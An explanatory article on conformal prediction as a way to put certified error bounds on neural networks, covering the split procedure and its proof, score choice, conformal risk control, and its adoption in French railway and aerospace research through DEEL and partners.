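# Conformal prediction for certifying machine learning: its use in French industrial research and the limits of its guarantees

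## What is conformal prediction, and why would a certifier care?

Conformal prediction is a statistical procedure for putting error bounds on the output of a predictive model. It measures a trained model's errors on examples that were not used in training, then uses those errors to replace each single answer with a set of answers, such as a range instead of a number, a few candidate labels instead of one, or an enlarged box instead of the one an image detector drew. The set contains the true answer at a rate the user chooses in advance, such as 90% or 99%, provided that new examples come from the same source as those used to measure the errors. This guarantee holds whatever the model, which explains much of the interest from engineers who want to use neural networks in trains and aircraft.

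Railway signalling is one such use. High-speed lines in France already show signals inside the driver's cab, but drivers on secondary lines still read lights beside the track because equipping the whole network would cost too much. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) addresses signal detection for a possible aid to these drivers. The team includes researchers from the railway operator SNCF, the electronics company Thales and the Toulouse research institute IRT Saint Exupéry. A neural network receives an image of the track ahead and draws a rectangle (a bounding box) around each signal. Later stages check the location and work out what the signal shows. If the box cuts off one of the lamps, those stages receive only part of the signal.

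Before such a system helps to run a train, a certifier (an authority or independent assessor) has to agree that the evidence for its safety is sufficient. The certifier will want to know how far the box can be from the real signal, and how often the error will exceed that distance.

In conventional certification, engineers write down what the system must do, list the ways it could fail, and rank each failure by its consequences. The worse the consequences, the rarer the failure must be. In civil aviation, a failure that could destroy a large aircraft should have a probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour. For hardware, engineers estimate such rates from component failure records. Software does not wear out, so assessors instead require a stricter development process when the possible harm is greater. The developer must also trace every requirement through the design to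 the part or code that fulfils it and to the test that checks it, and hand over the evidence.

A learned component fits badly into this scheme. Nobody can define a railway signal in terms of pixel values, so developers train a network on labelled pictures. Training produces millions of numerical weights, and no reviewer can read them like code or identify which ones fulfil a given requirement. The errors are also unfamiliar, because the network can misplace a box even when no part has broken and no programmer has made a mistake. Developers can still gather evidence about the network's behaviour, and a measured error rate with a stated bound is at least in a form that certifiers know how to use.

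### The network's own confidence score

A detector's confidence scores are not enough for a certifier. Each box comes with a score between 0 and 1, usually the product of an estimate that the box contains some object and an estimate of what kind of object it is. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, a study from Airbus and its partners on finding runways in aerial images, that this score often overstates or understates the real uncertainty and has no statistical guarantee. A score of 0.9 also concerns only whether a signal is there, and doesn't show how many pixels lie between the edge of the box and the edge of the signal. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that a signal the network overlooks has no score.

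Even as a statement about presence, the score is only useful if it is calibrated, meaning that detections with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. ("Calibration" has a different meaning in conformal prediction, explained below.) *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that LeNet, an old and fairly simple network, was close to calibrated, while the more accurate ResNet had an average confidence well above its accuracy. For some years, the standard summary was that neural networks are overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found the opposite fault in newer image classifiers. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images in a standard test correctly, but its confidence and accuracy differed by 9.4 percentage points on average, mostly because the scores were too low.

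Developers can correct scores after training. A simple rescaling reduced ConvNeXt's gap to 1.6 points. But such corrections work best on images like those used to fit them. On the most heavily corrupted images, rescaling made the gap for another network, EVA, 3.4 points larger than it was without correction. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes the same fragility in detectors, where scores can be too high or too low, and the errors can differ by object class and size. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime road scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Detection performance fell by as much as 62.9% at night, and how well confidence matched correctness depended on the type of detector. So an assessor who sees a score of 0.9 cannot tell, without further evidence,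 whether it is too high or too low.

Conformal prediction can start from the model's score and correct it using fresh data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure as a way to convert any heuristic notion of uncertainty, from any model, into a rigorous one.

### What the guarantee promises

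The fresh data, called calibration data, are labelled examples that engineers keep out of training and use only to set the size of the prediction sets. A prediction set is the range, region or list of labels that the procedure gives in place of a single answer. Angelopoulos and Bates use about 500 calibration examples in their introductory example. For railway signals, each calibration example is an image on which a person has marked the correct box. The network's errors on these images determine how wide a margin to add around each box it predicts on a new image (the next section explains the calculation). The enlarged box is the prediction set.

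The user also chooses an error level α, the highest average failure rate they accept. With α = 0.1, one box in ten may fail to contain the whole signal. Coverage is the rate at which prediction sets contain the true answer, so the target is at least 1 − α, here 90%. In the railway case, if the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable (a condition explained below), the enlarged box around a detected signal contains the entire signal with a probability of at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds for any network, good or bad, and for any number of calibration examples.

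The drawback of that generality is that a poor model gets large sets. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) note in their textbook, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, that the sets can even become infinite. A box as large as the whole image would always contain the signal but would not help a driver. The guarantee applies only to coverage, so anyone judging a conformal system also has to look at the size of the sets.

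The probability in the guarantee is also an average over all inputs and all possible calibration samples. Statisticians call this marginal coverage. Conditional coverage is the rate for a particular input, class or operating condition, such as signals seen at night, and it can be lower. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) gives an example with only two possible labels. A 95% procedure may sometimes return both labels, which is certain to be right, or an empty set, which is certain to be wrong. Both outcomes are compatible with being right 95% of the time, but anyone who sees either one knows that 95% is not the probability that this particular set is right. The 95% describes the procedure, so a certifier cannot take it as the probability that the prediction for a given image is right.

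### Exchangeability and "distribution-free"

Exchangeability is the assumption that the examples were equally likely to arrive in any order. Suppose an engineer writes the network's error for each calibration image on a separate card, adds a card for the new image, and shuffles the pack. The new card is no more likely than any other to carry the largest error. If the real sequence of examples behaves like the shuffled pack, past errors are a fair guide to the next one.

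Most statistics textbooks start from a stronger assumption, that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that every example comes from the same probability distribution and none affects another, as with repeated rolls of one die. Such data are always exchangeable, but the reverse is not true. When a dealer turns over cards from a shuffled pack, every order is equally likely, but the draws are not independent, because once the ace of spades has appeared, no later card can be the ace of spades. Conformal prediction needs only exchangeability, although in practice engineers mostly argue that their data are exchangeable by trying to collect data that are close to i.i.d.

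Data can easily fail to be exchangeable. Neighbouring video frames show nearly the same scene, so a long run of them gives an engineer much less information than the same number of separate images. Andéol and colleagues, who took their images from films of train journeys, left at least five seconds between selected frames to avoid repeatedly including the same railway signal. Calibrating only on images from summer days creates a different problem. An image from a winter night comes from a different distribution, and shuffling the calibration images does not fix that.

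Conformal prediction is almost always described as "distribution-free", which means that the user does not have to know the distribution of the data or assume that it has a particular shape, such as a bell curve. The guarantee still requires the calibration data and the data met in operation to follow the same distribution. If they differ, which is called a distribution shift, the stated coverage may no longer hold.

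### Other methods, and where this one came from

Conformal prediction has older and better-known alternatives. Bayesian methods derive a probability for each answer from an assumed model of how the data arise, and Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues (2002) warn in *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* that the results can mislead when the assumptions are wrong. Deep ensembles train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Zouzou and colleagues object to the amount of computing they need and to the fact that they, too, lack a guarantee. These critics work on conformal prediction themselves, and they make the choice sound more exclusive than it is, since a Bayesian model or an ensemble can supply the uncertainty estimate that a conformal procedure then corrects. The railway team decided on conformal prediction because reliable assumptions about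 industrial data are hard to find.

Conformal prediction came out of work on the theory of randomness. Vladimir Vovk studied in Moscow under the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who was interested in what makes a finite sequence look random. Vovk later worked with Alexander Gammerman at Royal Holloway, University of London. Gammerman (2025), in *Machine Learning*, reprints a 1996 lecture that describes the aim. Classifiers at the time drew a sharp boundary between classes, and Gammerman wanted them to express how much confidence each answer deserved.

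Two years later Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998), in *Learning by Transduction*, published a first version and tested it on telling handwritten 2s from 7s. It made five errors in 100, against one for the existing method, so they kept the existing classifier for the answers and used their own technique only to measure the confidence in each. Conformal prediction still works this way. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the statistician Glenn Shafer coined the name "conformal predictor" on 1 December 2003, while writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005) with Vovk and Gammerman. That book is still the standard reference.

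Early versions were slow because they had to retrain the model for every new example. In 2002, Papadopoulos and colleagues removed this obstacle with split conformal prediction, which divides the data in two, trains the model once on the first part and measures its errors once on the second. They tested it on Boston house prices, which ranged from $5,000 to $50,000, using several variants of the same underlying model. At a target of 99%, one variant covered 98.8% of the true prices with intervals of median width $15,400. Another covered 99.6%, but its intervals were typically $29,400 wide, well over half the price range. Nearly all the industrial work uses the split version, which leaves the trained network unchanged and requires only its outputs and a set of labelled examples.

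## How are past errors turned into a guaranteed error bound?

Split conformal prediction sorts a model's past errors and uses one of them as the margin for new predictions. The number of past errors and the chosen error level α determine which one.

### The procedure

Suppose a railway engineer has a neural network that estimates the distance to a signal from a camera image, and wants a range that will contain the true distance at least 90% of the time.

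1. Fix the model. The engineer trains the network, or takes one that somebody else has trained, and does not change it afterwards.
2. Compute a nonconformity score for each of n calibration examples. This is a number saying how badly an answer fits the model's prediction. Here it is the absolute error, the gap between the estimated and the true distance.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
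4. Take the score in position k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Call this score q̂.
5. For a new image, build the set of all answers that score no higher than q̂. With absolute errors, that is every distance within q̂ of the estimate.

Take 19 calibration images with these errors in metres (invented for illustration, and already sorted):

0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.2, 2.4, 2.8, 3.1, 3.7, 4.6, 7.9

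Since n + 1 is 20, the positions are easy to work out.

| Error level α | 20 × (1 − α) | Position k | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 16th | ±3.1 m |
| 0.1 | 18 | 18th | ±4.6 m |
| 0.05 | 19 | 19th (the largest) | ±7.9 m |
| 0.04 | 19.2 | 20th | no finite margin |

If the network estimates that a new signal is 120 m away, the 90% range runs from 115.4 m to 124.6 m. At α = 0.04, the rule requires the 20th smallest error, but there are only 19. By convention, q̂ is then infinite and the set contains every possible distance. The engineer would need at least 24 calibration images to get a finite margin at that level, and far more for the very small error levels discussed later.

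The formula uses n + 1 because it counts the new image's error along with the n known ones. Using n instead, a 96% target would give a margin of 7.9 m, the largest of the 19 known errors. The new error has a 1 in 20 chance of being larger than all of them, so that margin would achieve only 95%.

The calibration images must also not have been used to train the network. Training fits a network to its training images, so its errors on them tend to be smaller than its later errors. The guarantee does not otherwise depend on the training data. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) point out that the calibration and test images can come from a different distribution than the training images, so engineers can take a network trained for another purpose and calibrate it on their own data.

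### Why it works

The proof needs only the idea that every order is equally likely, as in a shuffled pack of cards. The calibration scores are S₁, …, Sₙ, and Sₙ₊₁ is the score of the new image's true answer, which the engineer does not know. Because the model is fixed, every score comes from the same calculation, so if the n + 1 examples are exchangeable, their scores are too.

Assume for now that no two scores are equal. If someone sorted all n + 1 scores together, Sₙ₊₁ would be equally likely to land in any position, with probability 1/(n+1) for each. The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is no larger than q̂, the k-th smallest calibration score. That happens when at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below Sₙ₊₁, which puts it somewhere in the first k positions of the combined list. So

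P(the set contains the true answer) = k/(n+1) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1) ≥ 1 − α.

In the example, the 19 known errors leave 20 places where the new one could fall: below the smallest, between two neighbours, or above the largest. Eighteen of those places lie below 4.6 m, and 18/20 is 90%. The argument does not depend on the quality of the network or the shape of the error distribution. The guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so one particular set of 19 images can give more or less than 90%.

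The same calculation also gives an upper limit on coverage. Rounding up adds less than 1 to (n+1)(1−α), so coverage is below 1 − α + 1/(n+1). With 19 images, coverage can exceed the target by almost five percentage points. At α = 0.07, (n+1)(1−α) is 18.6, so the engineer takes the 19th error and coverage is 95% instead of 93%. With 999 images, the excess is less than 0.1 percentage points.

Tied scores can break the upper bound. The lower bound still holds, because a tie can only make it easier for the new score to be no larger than q̂. Suppose the score is the rank that a classifier gives to the correct label, and the classifier always ranks it first. Every score is then 1, and the prediction sets always contain the correct label, whatever α the user chose. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues adds the probability of a tie to the upper bound, and also describes a version that breaks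 ties at random. The problem mostly affects scores that take few values, since precisely measured distances seldom tie.

### Choosing the score

The proof holds for any score, so the engineer can look for one that makes the prediction sets useful. The textbook calls the choice of score the most important decision in applying conformal prediction.

Using the absolute error gives every prediction the same margin. In the example, ±4.6 m applies to a signal 50 m away in sunshine and to one 800 m away in rain. If errors grow with distance, the ranges for near signals will be wider than necessary and those for far signals will miss the true value too often, even if 90% of all ranges contain it.

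A scaled score divides the error by an estimate of how large errors tend to be for that kind of input:

s(x, y) = |y − f̂(x)| / σ̂(x)

Here f̂(x) is the model's prediction for input x, y is a candidate answer, and σ̂(x) is the estimated size of the error. The margin becomes q̂ × σ̂(x). If q̂ is 2, an image with an estimated error of 1 m gets a margin of ±2 m, and one with an estimated error of 4 m gets ±8 m. The engineer has to fit σ̂ on the training data, like the model itself.

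The scaling helps only if it matches the real pattern of errors. Cordier, Blot and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible and Systematic Uncertainty Estimation with Conformal Prediction via the MAPIE library*, tested this at α = 0.1 with a simple version that divides the error by the prediction. On artificial data whose noise grew with the target, the scaled score gave good coverage across the range and the absolute error did not. On data with constant noise, the absolute error gave good coverage, while scaling made the intervals too wide for large values and too narrow for small ones. For house prices in Ames, Iowa, neither score worked well across the whole range. Engineers therefore need to study the model's errors before choosing a score.

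Conformalized quantile regression (CQR), which Yaniv Romano and colleagues introduced in 2019, handled the house prices better. It starts from two models instead of one. For α = 0.1, developers train the lower model to predict a value that the true answer falls below 5% of the time, and the upper model to predict a value that it falls below 95% of the time. Together they already form an interval, but its real coverage may be wrong. The score measures how far the true answer lies outside it:

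s(x, y) = max{lower(x) − y, y − upper(x)}

If the models predict 95 m to 110 m and the true distance is 112 m, the score is 2. If the true distance is 100 m, the score is −5, because it lies inside the interval, 5 m from the nearer end. Calibration then moves both ends of every interval outward by q̂, or inward if q̂ is negative because the original intervals were too wide. The resulting intervals can be lopsided and can vary in width from one input to the next. The method's practical drawback, as Cordier and colleagues note, is that a company with a finished model has to retrain or replace it, since an ordinary model does not predict quantiles.

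The choice of score can make a large difference to interval width. *PUNCC* (Mendil, Mossina and Vigouroux, 2023), a paper on a software library from Toulouse, compares several methods on California house prices. Every method's average coverage was within about two percentage points of the target. Intervals based on absolute errors had an average width of 1.22 with one neural network and 1.14 with another, in the dataset's price units. A scaled score gave 0.62, and CQR combined with cross-validation gave 0.80. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score, because each method used a different kind of underlying model, and a more accurate model also produces narrower intervals.

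For classifiers, the set is a list of labels. The least-ambiguous classifier (LAC) score is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label. After calibration, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 1 − q̂. In the textbook's version of adaptive prediction sets (APS), a label's score is the combined probability of all the labels that the network ranks above it. The top label scores zero and is always in the set, and further labels are added in order of probability as long as their scores do not exceed q̂.

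The table applies both scores to a classifier that labels a signal as red, yellow or green. The probabilities are invented, and q̂ is 0.6 for LAC and 0.8 for APS.

| Image | Red | Yellow | Green | LAC set | APS set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | red | red, yellow |
| Against the sun | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.13 | red, yellow | red, yellow |
| Fog | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.27 | none | red, yellow, green |

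LAC gives smaller sets than APS, and if the network's probabilities are close to the true ones, no other method gives smaller sets on average for the same overall coverage. But LAC can also return an empty set, as it does for the fog image, where no label is likely enough to include. APS gives a longer list for the harder image, and when the probabilities are accurate, its coverage is more uniform across inputs.

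Cordier and colleagues saw the same trade-off with a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes. All the calibrated methods reached the target coverage. LAC had the smallest sets on average, but some were empty. APS covered more than necessary at low error levels. A randomized version of APS, which sometimes leaves out the last label, corrected this but produced empty sets when the network was confident. An empty set therefore suggests doubt under LAC but confidence under randomized APS, so anyone designing a system to react to empty sets has to know which score produced them.

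APS sets can become very long when a classifier has hundreds of possible labels, because it takes many tiny probabilities to reach the threshold. Regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) add a penalty to labels that rank below a chosen position. Mendil and colleagues tried both methods on ResNet-50, an image classifier, with 2,048 calibration images and a small penalty that took effect at the sixth label. On pictures from ten dissimilar classes, RAPS cut the average set from 7.45 labels to 4.78. On ten breeds of dog, which the network identified correctly only 26% of the time, it cut the average from 40.63 to 21.21, with almost no change in coverage. The sets could exceed ten labels because the network could assign any of the classes it had learned. A list of 21 labels is still of little use to a user, and a better score cannot make up for such an inaccurate classifier.

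The engineer must choose the score without using the calibration data. Trying ten scores on the calibration images and keeping the one with the narrowest intervals would favour a score that happens to suit those images, and a new image would no longer be interchangeable with them. Bounding boxes have four sides instead of one value, so they need their own scores, described in the section on pedestrians, signals and runways.

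### When data are scarce

Holding back calibration data leaves fewer examples for training. With a million images this hardly matters, but with a few hundred the engineer may get both a weaker model and a rough estimate of its errors. Full conformal prediction, the original and slower form, uses every example for both training and calibration. For each possible answer, it adds the new input with that answer to the data, retrains the model, and checks whether the new example's score is unusual compared with the other scores.

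Cross-validation is a compromise in which the engineer divides the data into K parts and trains K models, each on all the parts but one. Every example then gets an error from a model that did not train on it. There is no guarantee if the engineer then trains a final model on all the data and uses the sorted errors to set its margin. The textbook gives a deliberately absurd counterexample in which the true answer is always 0, and the training method produces a model that always predicts 0 if it trains on an even number of examples and 1 if it trains on an odd number. If an odd total is divided into parts of odd size, each of the K models trains on an even number of examples and makes no errors. The final model trains on an odd number, so it predicts 1 with a margin of zero and is always wrong.

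The CV+ method avoids this by using the K models themselves for the new prediction. For each of the n examples in the data, the engineer takes the model that did not train on it and uses that model to predict the output for the new input. Subtracting the model's error on the example from this prediction gives a possible lower end for the interval, and adding it gives a possible upper end. The engineer then picks the upper end in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, counting up from the lowest, and the lower end in the same position, counting down from the highest. Jackknife+ is the version with K = n, where each model leaves out a single example.

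However, jackknife+ has a weaker guarantee of at least 1 − 2α coverage, which is 80% when α is 0.1, and the bound for CV+ can be lower by up to 2/√n. The factor of two appears because the rank argument no longer applies. In split conformal prediction, one model computes all the scores, so they form a single ranking. In jackknife+ and CV+, different models compare different pairs of examples, so A can look stranger than B, B stranger than C, and C stranger than A. More examples can therefore look unusually strange than a single ranking would allow.

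Actual coverage may be much better than the guarantee. In the California test, CQR intervals built with ten-fold cross-validation came within about two percentage points of the target coverage on average. A certifier who wants a proven 90% from jackknife+ must still set α = 0.05. Cordier and colleagues list more conservative "minmax" variants that restore the 1 − α guarantee.

Computing time is the other obstacle, because Jackknife+ needs one trained model per example. The railway dataset that Andéol and colleagues built has 3,414 images, so the method would require 3,414 trained detectors. The team used split conformal prediction with existing detectors.

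### Bounding an average loss

Coverage counts every failure equally, whether a box cuts one row of pixels off a signal or misses half of it. Avoiding every small cut may require margins so wide that the boxes are no longer useful. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the procedure to losses that measure how bad each failure is, such as the fraction of the signal left outside the box. The extended procedure bounds the expected value of the loss, which statisticians call the risk.

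The user needs a family of prediction sets that grow with a setting λ. For a signal detector, λ could be the number of pixels added to each side of the box. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration example i at that setting. The loss must have a known maximum B, and it must never increase when λ increases. At the largest setting it must be no greater than α, which is easy to arrange if that setting makes the box as large as the image. (There is also a technical condition on how the loss may jump as λ changes, which common losses satisfy.)

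Write R̂(λ) for the average loss over the n calibration examples. The rule is to choose

λ̂ = inf{λ : n/(n+1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α}

where "inf" means, in practice, the smallest λ that meets the condition. The result is that the expected loss on a new example is at most α.

The proof starts with a hypothetical case in which the new example's loss is already known. In that case, λ′ can be defined as the smallest setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 examples is at most α. Because λ′ doesn't depend on the order of the examples, and under exchangeability the new example is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, its expected loss at λ′ equals the average, which is at most α.

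In practice, an engineer cannot see the new loss and so assumes it takes its largest possible value, B, which adds the term B/(n+1) to the average. If the average over all n + 1 examples is acceptable when the unknown loss is B, it is acceptable for any smaller value, so λ̂ is at least as large as λ′. Since a larger setting never increases the loss, the expected loss at λ̂ is also at most α.

Suppose there are 99 calibration images, B is 1 and α is 0.1. The condition becomes

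0.99 × R̂(λ) + 0.01 ≤ 0.1, so R̂(λ) ≤ 0.09/0.99 ≈ 0.091.

The average calibration loss has to be slightly below the target to allow for the loss on an unseen image. If a margin of 10 pixels leaves an average of 9.3% of the signal outside the box and a margin of 15 pixels leaves 6.4%, an engineer with 99 images has to choose 15 pixels, even though 9.3% is below the 10% target. With 999 images, the limit on the average loss rises to about 9.9%, and 10 pixels would be enough. With fewer than nine images, B/(n+1) alone exceeds α, so no average loss could satisfy the condition.

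Coverage is the special case in which the loss is 1 if the set misses the true answer and 0 if it contains it. The expected loss is then the probability of a miss. With λ as the threshold on the score, Lᵢ(λ) is 1 when Sᵢ is larger than λ, and the condition becomes

(number of scores above λ + 1)/(n+1) ≤ α.

For the 19 distance errors and α = 0.1, at most one error may exceed λ. The smallest λ that satisfies this is the 18th error in increasing order, 4.6 m, as before. In general, the condition requires at least (n+1)(1−α) scores to be at or below λ, which is the split conformal rule.

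There is also a limit to how far risk control can push the expected loss below α. If the examples are independent and the loss does not tend to jump at any particular setting, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n+1). Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues tested the method on a network that marks gut polyps in medical images, using the fraction of polyp pixels missed as the loss. With 1,000 calibration images and α = 0.1, the expected loss should be between about 0.098 and 0.1 if those conditions hold. The average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 0.0987. In a similar test on photographs containing several kinds of object, with 4,000 calibration images, the average was 0.0996.

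These figures are average losses, which don't show how the failures are distributed. An average of 0.1 could mean that every box leaves out a tenth of its signal, or that one box in ten misses its signal completely and the rest contain all of it. The difference matters a lot if a later stage has to read the lamps. Someone who needs the whole signal in the box should use the stricter coverage loss, or define a loss that counts a missing lamp as a complete failure.

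The requirement that the loss never increase with λ also excludes some natural losses. A larger box leaves out less of the signal but takes in more background, so a loss that penalizes both could fall and then rise. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the rule can then fail completely, with an expected loss arbitrarily close to B. They fix this by replacing the loss at each value of λ with the largest loss at that value or any higher one. This restores the guarantee but gives useful results only if the original loss was already nearly non-increasing.

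Later work relaxes the requirement that the loss never increase. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the risk is controlled if the choice of λ is stable, meaning roughly that leaving out one example does not matter much. A loss that never increases ensures this stability, but other losses can qualify if someone proves stability in another way. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) obtains guarantees for a finite list of settings when the calibration set is large compared with the list. For losses that never increase, *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a way to improve any valid rule for choosing λ while still assuming only exchangeability.

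## How did French industrial research come to use it?

Conformal prediction entered French industry mainly through Toulouse, where companies that build aircraft, cars and trains were already working together on getting neural networks approved for critical systems. In 2020, researchers there published a safety bound that was not based on conformal prediction. A joint white paper discussed conformal prediction in 2021, and applications followed in 2022.

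### DEEL and its partners

The shared project is DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning). Two Toulouse institutes lead its French half. ANITI researches artificial intelligence, and IRT Saint Exupéry is a technological research institute whose industrial and academic members help fund and carry out its work. IRT Saint Exupéry's *DEEL team wins the Best paper award at the international workshop WAISE* lists Airbus, Thales, Renault, the car-parts supplier Continental, SNCF, the space agency CNES and the defence procurement agency DGA among the French partners. In Québec, the AI institute IVADO and the aerospace consortium CRIAQ work with firms such as Bombardier and Bell Helicopter.

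Much of the funding is public. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges funding from the French state's investment programme, Canada's natural sciences research council and Québec's economy ministry. DEEL then had a team of 60, with statisticians working at the same site as company engineers who specialized in safety and certification. Several of the same people were involved at each stage of conformal prediction's adoption.

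### A safety margin for braking distances

Aircraft makers have detailed physical models that compute how much runway an aircraft needs to stop. Authorities have validated these reference models, but the models need too much memory and computing time to run on board. Engineers can train a small neural network, called a surrogate, to imitate one. A surrogate that overestimates the distance makes the crew overcautious, but underestimating it is worse because the aircraft could run off the end of the runway.

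Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta (2020), in *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*, therefore defined safety as over-estimation. Mélanie Ducoffe and Jayant Sen Gupta worked at Airbus, and Sébastien Gerchinovitz at IRT Saint Exupéry. For an input X drawn at random, a surrogate f̂ of the reference model f is (1 − ε)-safe if

P(f̂(X) ≥ f(X)) ≥ 1 − ε.

The simplest way to make a surrogate safer is to add a fixed distance to all its predictions. "Shifted" in the title refers to this increase, not to distribution shift. To choose the distance, an engineer can run both models on a set of calibration inputs and take the largest underestimate. Adding that much removes every failure in the calibration data. But the engineer has then used the same data to choose and check the shift, so an ordinary error estimate would be too optimistic. The team solved this with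 a bound that holds for all possible shifts at once, including the one the engineer picks after seeing the data.

*Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) reports results from an industrial dataset with 181,000 calibration points. Two unshifted networks under-estimated the braking distance 53% and 55% of the time. After shifting, the measured rate on test data was at most 1 in 100,000, and the proven limit was 4 in 10,000. Shifting made the predictions less accurate. The unshifted networks had a mean squared error below 6, while the best shifted one had 94, even though the team had trained it with a loss function designed to keep the shift small.

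This bound rests on Bernstein's inequality, not on conformal prediction. The inequality is a standard result on how far the frequency of an event in a sample can lie from its true probability, and it requires independent samples. The method is still very close to split conformal prediction. If the nonconformity score is the amount by which the network under-estimates, the largest of 181,000 scores is the conformal margin for an error level of 1 in 181,001, or about 5.5 in a million. This is far lower than the Bernstein limit of 4 in 10,000, but it is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn, while the Bernstein limit applies to the set they drew, with a one-in-a-billion chance of drawing a set for which it fails.

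For the braking problem, engineers can also generate as many labelled examples as they like, because the reference model gives the right answer for any input. Few other problems have this advantage. With camera images, for example, somebody usually has to label each one.

### What the white paper asked for

DEEL's certification working group released its white paper in March 2021, after a first version in June 2020. The contributors came from Airbus, Thales, Safran, Renault, Continental, the railway company SNCF and several other organizations. One of the reviewers was from EASA, the European aviation safety agency. The group identified seven main challenges for certifying machine learning. The first was probabilistic assessment, or how to state a learned component's chance of error in a form a safety analysis can use.

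Part of the difficulty is that safety engineers measure failures per hour, while machine learning developers measure errors per image. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that makes one error per 1,000 obstacles. That comes to 0.06 failures per hour in a city with one obstacle a minute, but 0.001 in the countryside with one obstacle an hour. A certifier therefore cannot judge an error rate without knowing how often the system makes a decision.

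Estimating the error rate in operation from the error rate on a dataset is harder still. Classical learning theory bounds the difference, but the bound depends on the model's complexity. For a deep network with a complexity of 100,000 on the usual measure, keeping the difference to about 1 in 100,000 would take around 10¹⁵ training examples. The group judged this approach correct in theory but unworkable in practice, and listed finding a tractable method among the open challenges. They also wanted an index that could show during operation whether the component was working properly, and loss functions that reflect harm, because overlooking a pedestrian is much worse than braking for one who isn't there.

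The group introduced conformal prediction as an alternative to unreliable confidence scores. They listed as advantages that it needs no retraining and works with any model that outputs a probability distribution. In fact, the method works just as well with a model that outputs a single number, such as a distance.

Conformal prediction met some of the group's requests better than others. Its guarantee does not depend on the network's complexity, so 99,999 calibration examples are enough for prediction sets with an average failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Comparing this number with 10¹⁵ is a little unfair, because a conformal procedure can enlarge its sets until they contain the correct answer often enough, while the older bound applies to single answers. Even 99,999 examples can be collected only for some applications. The method also only partly answers the group's question about real operation,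 because the guarantee assumes that operating data follow the same distribution as the calibration data. Someone still has to convert errors per image into failures per hour as well.

### Why it suited these firms

A company that wants to certify a neural network can use conformal prediction whether it has spent years developing the network or bought it from a supplier who does not reveal how it works. In slides for a public webinar in January 2024, Mendil and colleagues from the DEEL team described the method as "model agnostic", meaning that it makes no assumptions about the network, and as post-processing, meaning that it is applied after training. In one demonstration, they could only send images to an object detector through a programming interface and receive boxes, which is all the method needs. ANITI, which hosted the webinar, advertised the PUNCC library to users who did not want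 to retrain their models.

The slides also list a finite-sample guarantee, meaning that the conformal guarantee holds whether an engineer has 200 labelled images or 2,000. Many other statistical results become exact only as the amount of data grows without limit, and the engineer cannot tell how large their error is with a dataset of that size.

Conformal prediction also requires little computation, since the network runs only once on each calibration example. Airbus has also worked on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a network's behaviour for every input in a given region. This gives a much stronger result than an average error rate, but can take far longer. Ducoffe reports that a complete check of one aircraft collision-avoidance network took 198 hours. An incomplete method took 15 minutes but could prove only 74% of the cases safe. Networks that process images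 are usually much larger than this one.

To use conformal prediction, the firms need extra labelled data. A company that already collects images to train its networks can set some aside without much difficulty, at least for error levels such as 10% or 1%.

### Pedestrians, trains and gas

DEEL's first prominent result was *Object Detection With Probabilistic Guarantees*, which uses conformal prediction to add margins to the boxes that a detector draws around pedestrians. It won the best paper award in September 2022 at WAISE, a workshop on safety engineering for AI. According to IRT Saint Exupéry, its six authors came from Thales, Renault, Continental and the institute itself. Four of them had already contributed to the white paper on certification requirements: Florence de Grancey of Thales, Lucian Alecu of Continental, and Gerchinovitz and Franck Mamalet of IRT Saint Exupéry. A fifth, David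 Vigouroux, was on DEEL's core team.

Two SNCF employees, Cyril Cappi and Laurent Gardès, also helped write the white paper. SNCF researchers then helped apply the same idea to railway signals in the 2023 study by Andéol and colleagues.

Meanwhile, a second programme, Confiance.ai, was drawing in companies from other industries. Its members came from defence, transport, manufacturing and energy. It aimed to design trustworthy AI for critical systems and bring it into industrial use, and uncertainty was one of its main research topics. The programme had four years and a budget of €45 million, according to the August 2022 slides for *Robust Gas Demand Forecasting With Conformal Prediction* (Mendil, Mossina and colleagues, 2022).

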